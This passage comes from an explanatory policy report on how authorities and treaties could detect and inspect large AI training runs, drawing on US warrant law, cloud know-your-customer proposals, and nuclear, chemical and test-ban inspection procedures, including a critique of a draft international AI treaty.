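Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* advises investigators that attention will now shift to whether these warrants are specific enough and limit the data they collect on uninvolved people. A geofence around a data centre would include fewer uninvolved people than one around a street, since few people enter a data centre by chance. But if the site is shared, the geofence would still include cleaners and other customers' engineers.

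### Demanding records of every large customer

Suppose a leaked file shows that somebody trained a large model on a particular host's machines but doesn't show who it was. The authority could ask the host to list every customer that used more than 7 million chip-hours in the past year, roughly what 10^25 operations take on the chips in the example. That equals about 800 chips running all year and costs €14 million, so the list would include companies and perhaps universities but hardly any private individuals.

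*Chatrie* probably does not make this demand a search. The US Supreme Court distinguished location data from bank records and did not overrule its 1976 decision that bank records are unprotected. A bill for chip-hours is closer to a bank record than to location data, because the customer knows that the host measures its use. But Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that the majority had drawn no clear line for other company records, such as those of a person's online purchases.

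Hosts and customers will probably dispute that. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests* suggests that the decision gives businesses stronger grounds to contest broad demands. Their case would be much stronger if the authority also asked for job logs and checkpoints. The majority compared location history to emails and documents, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, would have asked instead whether the data was Chatrie's property. Under either approach, files a customer keeps in its account look more private than the host's own billing records.

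The authority could reduce the risk by asking in stages, with a judge's approval for each:

1. The host lists the customers above the limit by number, without names.
2. It gives the cluster size and dates for those that used at least 5,000 connected chips for a month or more.
3. It names only those whose use fits the suspected run.

The order should fix these criteria in advance. In *Chatrie*, the officers initially asked for further data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, in a separate opinion, objected that the warrant had left such choices to the police. An AI regulator should not rely on the host to protect the host's customers, particularly if the host wants to stay on good terms with the regulator.

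American tax law has a similar procedure. The Internal Revenue Service can ask a court to approve a "John Doe" summons for records about people it cannot name, if it has a reasonable basis to believe that an identifiable group may have broken tax law and cannot readily get the information elsewhere. In 2017 a federal court enforced one against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, but only after the agency had narrowed it to the roughly 14,000 users with at least $20,000 of a given type of transaction in a year. A law on training runs could use the same test, with a threshold in chip-hours instead of dollars.

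### Identity checks for cloud customers

An authority would have less need to work backwards to identify an operator if hosts had to verify their customers' identities from the start. The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed such a duty for American cloud providers with foreign customers, together with the rule on reporting those customers' training runs. The National Law Review compares this duty to banks' checks on their customers. The proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services and the people who ultimately own a customer, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2024). A foreign shell company therefore could not have passed the identity check just by producing its registration certificate.

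The proposal had not become law as of March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. The identity checks rested on an executive order from January 2021, so President Trump's revocation of the later order behind the reporting rule did not in itself remove their legal basis.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department also said it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls on advanced chips and models. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no American export control would then restrict the sale of cloud computing as such. A foreign customer that could not lawfully import a chip might still be able to rent one through the cloud.

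The 2024 proposal would have solved only part of the problem. It did not cover American customers with American owners, although they can hide a training run as easily as anyone else. A verified customer could still have been acting for somebody else, for example as a front company with a willing director. The checks also would not have applied to developers that own their machines.

For very large runs, however, the checks would cost little compared with what the customer pays. At €2 per chip-hour, the example run would cost nearly €140 million, and a host that accepts that much without knowing who is paying is either careless or complicit. The payments would normally pass through banks, which already have to identify their customers. An operator of this size is therefore unlikely to stay completely anonymous, and an authority will often find it harder to establish who controls the company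 named on the account.

Requiring hosts to identify every customer, foreign or domestic, that uses more than 7 million chip-hours a year would solve much of that problem without covering small businesses. Hosts would also have to record who owns each customer, add up usage across linked accounts, and keep the records for several years after the run. The rule would not cover a pooled run in which each participant rents eight chips, because eight chips running all year use about 70,000 chip-hours, a hundredth of the threshold.

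## Inspections between states under treaties

Officials may not enter a data centre in another country without that country's permission, which it can give in advance by joining a treaty. No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI training runs. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, for instance, relies on reports from its members. The nearest models are arms control treaties, which set different conditions for entry. A special nuclear inspection needs the agreement of the suspected state. A challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless a large majority of governments votes to stop it, while an inspection for a secret nuclear test needs 30 governments to vote in favour.

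### Special inspections of nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of its agreements with these states follow a 1970s model text, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. In routine inspections, officials have access only to agreed points in declared facilities and the records kept there.

Paragraph 73 allows a special inspection if the IAEA considers the information from a state inadequate, even after hearing the state's explanations. The IAEA does not have to suspect a weapon. A gap in the accounts is enough, much as 29 million unexplained chip-hours might be in a treaty on training runs. Paragraph 77 then sets out the procedure:

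1. The IAEA and the state consult "forthwith".
2. The IAEA may visit additional places "in agreement with the State".
3. If they disagree, the state can take the dispute to the IAEA's Board of Governors or to arbitration.
4. If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to grant it without waiting for the dispute to end. The Board has 35 members and normally decides by simple majority.

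Paragraph 77 sets no deadline for any of these steps. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, but inspectors have no right to force their way in.

In 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to accept. The IAEA says the protocol's main aim is to give assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. The protocol lets inspectors visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state never declared. A state that cannot let them in must try to satisfy them another way, for example with samples from a neighbouring location.

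### North Korea in 1993

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its agreement with the IAEA took effect only in 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel in 1990. Separating plutonium leaves liquid waste, whose composition should match that of the plutonium. The IAEA said it did not, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, and samples from them might have settled the question.

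The IAEA first proposed an informal visit, because it had never used a special inspection at an undeclared site and thought requesting one would seem dramatic. When that failed, by its own later account, it sent a mission to Pyongyang on 20 January 1993 to explain that it could not verify the declaration without more information. On 9 February it formally requested access to the two sites. According to the IAEA, North Korea agreed to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused to open the sites. North Korea said they were military.

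The Board called on North Korea to cooperate on 25 February and again on 18 March. Between the two resolutions, North Korea gave the three months' notice the treaty requires for withdrawal. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider withdrawing but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, as the anti-nuclear group WISE reported at the time. It still did not let inspectors into the two sites.

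In May 1994 North Korea removed about 8,000 used fuel rods from its reactor. According to NK News, workers deliberately jumbled the rods in storage baskets so that later tests could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had already made. That October, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its nuclear programme in return for two new reactors. Under the deal, inspectors would not check North Korea's original declaration until builders had completed a significant portion of the reactor project, according to the United Nations (1996). The deal collapsed in 2002, before construction reached that point, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

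The procedure did turn a refusal into a formal finding of breach in 51 days, and the IAEA never had to prove that the hidden plutonium existed. But nobody got into the sites, and North Korea had time to destroy the best remaining evidence. In the running example, a site with ten times the capacity could complete the training run almost three times in 51 days. The only publicly known special inspection the IAEA has carried out was in Romania in 1992, at the new government's request.

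### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, removed the suspected state's right to bargain over whether an inspection takes place. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The timetable comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*:

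1. The accusing state sends a request to the Convention's Executive Council and to the Director-General of the organisation that runs the inspections. It must identify the site, the rule it thinks the other state has broken and the information behind its concern.
2. The Director-General notifies the suspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
3. The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. It can do so only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, and only by three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. The accusing and suspected states may not take part in the decision.
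4. Within 36 hours of landing, the inspectors must be at the site's perimeter, where they can record and check vehicles leaving.
5. Within 108 hours of landing, the suspected state must let them in. They can then stay for up to 84 hours.

The suspected state may therefore have five days between the warning and the inspectors' entry. That is fast for diplomacy, but in five days the example cluster could perform another 2.8 × 10^24 operations, and its operator could easily delete the logs. The checks at the perimeter would not help much, because the Convention exempts staff and their private cars, so an employee could walk out with the weights on a portable drive.

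No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's almost 30 years. No member requested one even after investigators from the Convention's own organisation concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017, after Syria joined. One explanation for the lack of requests is that the threat of inspection has deterred violations, but that does not explain the Syrian case.

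The political risks explain more. Inspectors might find nothing, especially after five days' warning, and the accused state could present their report as proof of innocence. The accusing state has to reveal some of its evidence, which might expose a spy or the abilities of a satellite. The accused state can also retaliate by requesting an inspection in return. Members also have a milder option under Article IX, which is to demand an explanation, due within ten days. In 2021, 45 states used it to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia replied with questions of its own.

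If a treaty on training runs made inspections routine, with visits to a few sites in every large country each year, a government could request an inspection without starting a diplomatic crisis.

### On-site inspections for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article IV, any member can request an inspection to clarify whether one has taken place (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 2026). The request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, a state's own technical evidence (such as satellite images), or both.

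The suspected state has up to 72 hours to offer an explanation. The treaty's Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. If the Council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. They can search up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 60 days, and the Council can extend this by 70 more.

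The inspectors report to the Council within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to end it. Inspectors have practised the procedure in exercises but have never used it, because the treaty is not yet in force. It still requires ratification by several states, including the United States and China.

| Procedure | Vote | Time limits | If the state refuses |
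|---|---|---|---|
| Special nuclear inspection | Simple majority of the Board to demand urgent access | None fixed | Report to the Security Council |
| Chemical challenge inspection | 31 of 41 to stop it | 12 hours to vote, entry within 108 hours of landing | Measures by the members, and referral to the United Nations in grave cases |
| Inspection for a nuclear test | 30 of 51 to start it | 96 hours to vote, arrival within six days of the request | Measures by the members, and referral to the United Nations |

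The slower timetable suits nuclear tests because an underground explosion leaves radioactive traces that inspectors can detect weeks later. Training records can disappear in minutes, so the rule for chemical weapons is the better model for AI. That rule also makes an inspection harder to block through alliances, because a powerful state might persuade 22 governments to abstain but would struggle to find 31 willing to declare a serious request frivolous.

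### Managed access

Governments would be unlikely to agree to such inspections if inspectors could look at everything. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore lets the inspected state negotiate what inspectors can see inside the site, which is called managed access. The state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and allow only one inspector into some areas. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular banned chemicals are present.

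In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. If inspectors may not enter a room, for example, the state could let them look in from the doorway. The inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows an inspected state to cover its computers and log them off. This makes sense in a chemical plant, where the computers are incidental, but it would ruin an inspection of a training run, because the computers are what the inspectors need to examine. A treaty on AI would have to protect the contents of the computers while letting inspectors see what the computers are doing.

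By analogy with the rule on samples, inspectors could run software that both sides had checked in advance and that reported only whether a job had exceeded the permitted number of operations. They would not see the code, data or weights. Baker and colleagues propose running this analysis on small clusters that both sides can physically guard. The unsolved problems they list include building those clusters and detecting code designed to fool the checks.

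The Convention also allows random selective access, in which inspectors choose a sample of buildings or rooms. If inspectors examined 30 of the example cluster's roughly 2,000 eight-chip servers at random, they would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of 200 servers assigned to a banned job. The chance would fall to 26 per cent if the job used only 20 servers. Sampling would also work only if the operator could not move the job after learning which servers the inspectors had chosen.

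### How a treaty reaches a private company

A treaty binds states, but a private company usually owns the site to be inspected, so the state needs a domestic law that obliges the company to let inspectors in. *Title 22* of the U.S. Code contains such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law is a detailed model for AI inspections, although it does not cover AI itself.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* gives a company four hours to say whether it consents to a challenge inspection. The government first sends the company a notice that includes the accusing state's reasons. If officials cannot deliver the notice to the owner and the person in charge, they may post it at the site, which would be useful for a cluster whose operator nobody can identify. The rules also cover facilities that never had to declare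 anything.

The company may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason". The government must then ask a judge for a warrant, normally without the company present. A routine inspection requires only an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue if the government shows, among other things, that inspectors chose the site under the treaty's procedures. A challenge inspection requires a criminal warrant based on probable cause. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

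The Convention and the US law that implements it set different thresholds for an inspection. Under the Convention, one state's concern is enough for an inspection to go ahead unless 31 governments call the request frivolous or otherwise improper. In the United States, the same concern might not persuade a judge that a violation had probably occurred. The Convention allows for this by requiring a state to give the greatest access that its constitutional rules on searches permit. If the judge refused to allow the inspection, the United States would still have to address the accusation another way.

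Congress also added two limits that are harder to reconcile with the treaty. The President may refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the Convention lets a state protect secrets during an inspection but not refuse one. Samples may not leave the United States for analysis, so a foreign government has to trust an American laboratory's results. Other countries could copy both limits, and under a treaty on AI this would let a government keep inspectors out of the data centres that most worried its rivals.

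An American law on training runs would probably need the same two kinds of warrant. Inspectors could make routine visits to registered data centres under an administrative warrant. If Congress kept the rule requiring a criminal warrant for suspected secret sites, it would have to make the banned training a crime.

### A draft treaty on AI training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have written a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would set these limits:

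| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training with more than 10^22 operations | Allowed only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it in writing |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

The example run is 100 times the limit for new models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, was about three times the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so a small hidden cluster would have little use.

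Most checking would take place at declared sites, where inspectors, cameras and sensors would monitor the chips continuously. Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site on the basis of "credible information", a term the draft does not define. Once an Executive Council approved the request, the suspected state would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, which would prevent an employee from walking out with the model weights. Each country would have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year.

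Even 24 hours might be too long to prevent a breach, since the example cluster would pass 10^24 operations in 43 hours. The draft therefore depends on finding clusters before training starts. It gives members 120 days to move all larger clusters to declared sites, so possessing an undeclared one would itself be a breach.

The voting rule is the draft treaty's weakest point. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it could approve an inspection only by consensus. Articles III and X do not exclude a member from decisions about its own territory, so either country could veto an inspection there. Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making has to reflect the power of the two countries, and neither would be likely to join a treaty that let others outvote it. Both would keep their own intelligence services and have inspectors at each other's declared sites. But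 those inspectors would not be present at a secret site, and the veto would make a challenge inspection nearly useless there.

The draft sets no specific penalty for refusing an inspection. A refusal would break the duty to grant access, and the Council could respond by demanding more monitoring, taking away chips or calling for sanctions. Those decisions would also need consensus, so any member could block them.

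Individual states would have more freedom to use force than to inspect. Article XII would let any member take "Protective Actions" against a state or group if there was credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. They would have to be proportionate and a last resort, but the Council would review them only afterwards. The United States could therefore bomb a warehouse in China without asking the Council, even if China had vetoed an inspection of it.

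Scher and colleagues reply that states would act in self-defence regardless of any treaty, and that written conditions would deter cheating and make abuse less likely. The conditions might restrain members somewhat, but the United Nations Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and most governments would probably not regard a training run as an armed attack. The treaty also could not take away the rights of countries that had not joined, although the draft allows action against them too. It would be safer to allow force only after an inspection has taken place or been refused, except in an emergency.

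Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept the draft. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with measures to increase transparency and trust.

### An international agency and remote verification

Under other proposals, a new international agency would carry out inspections. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict how widely companies deployed them. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, said the following month that he favoured such an agency. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, but neither has inspection powers.

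The comparison with the IAEA has limits. Nuclear inspectors measure a physical material that is hard to produce and leaves traces, whereas a copied model has no material to measure. Chips are a closer equivalent to uranium because few companies make them and inspectors can count them. But as North Korea showed, an agency like the IAEA cannot force a state to admit inspectors and can only report the refusal.

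In 2023, a group led by the political scientist Robert Trager proposed an international agency that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each government enforced common standards. Member countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Foreign inspectors would seldom need to enter a private data centre, and an uncooperative government would lose trade without anyone having to prove that a secret training run had taken place. However, a government could regulate its companies strictly while running a secret project of its own.

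Technology might reduce the need for visits. Besides the network taps and power sensors described earlier, Baker and colleagues consider security features built into chips, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. These six methods are largely independent, so if a state evaded one, another could still detect the violation. Each method, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance on its own.

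The methods that rely on people could begin before the monitoring devices are ready. The devices could monitor only the chips they were attached to, so challenge inspections would still be needed for undeclared sites, though they might become rarer and better targeted.

### Espionage, sovereignty and false accusations

Governments have good reason to fear that inspectors will spy. In 1999 American officials admitted that intelligence agents had worked undercover in the United Nations teams that searched Iraq for banned weapons. A data centre would be a more tempting target than most weapons sites, because a spy who copied a model's weights would have the finished model.

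The Chemical Weapons Convention reduces the risk of inspectors leaking secrets partly by keeping nationals of both the accusing and the inspected state off the team. The accusing state may propose an observer, whom the inspected state can reject. Under the draft AI treaty, by contrast, Chinese inspectors at declared sites would have to approve the code for American training runs, and vice versa. The draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but they could still remember a clever technique. Scher and colleagues accept such leaks as a drawback of their plan. Neutral inspectors using software that gave only a yes or no answer would leak less, but the two governments might not trust them.

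Objections about sovereignty are weaker in law than in politics. A state that joins a treaty has consented to its inspections, and its rivals have to accept the same ones. In practice, powerful states often keep some way to avoid inspections, such as the American President's right to refuse them, and they can also withdraw from the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, which is half the length of the example run. A site with ten times the capacity could finish the run in a fifth of the notice period. A treaty on AI would need a longer notice period, with inspections continuing throughout. Smaller countries have a stronger complaint about the draft, because a Council on which they had no seat could require them to admit inspectors.

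False accusations could be malicious, but many would be honest mistakes. As the earlier example of heat images showed, most sites flagged by a single signal may be innocent. Each mistake would disrupt an innocent company's work and make the next inspection request less credible, so a treaty should require at least two independent kinds of evidence for each request.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also discourages abuse by having the Council review, after an inspection, whether the accusing state misused its right to request one. If it did, the Council can consider making that state pay some of the costs. An annual limit, like the 20 inspections in the draft AI treaty, protects states from harassment more directly. But a government that had already received all 20 could start a secret training run knowing that nobody could demand another inspection until the following year.

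The hardest question is how to treat a state that refuses an inspection for a legitimate reason, such as protecting a military data centre. If other members presumed it guilty, a rival could use a false accusation to force it to either reveal its secrets or damage its reputation. But without any presumption of guilt, a state could refuse with few consequences. The draft AI treaty has a useful compromise for declared sites, which requires chips to be switched off if inspectors cannot verify what they are being used for. A treaty could apply the same rule when a state refuses a challenge inspection. The state could keep inspectors out but would have to shut down its machines, and inspectors at the perimeter could measure heat and power to check that the machines stayed off until the dispute was over.
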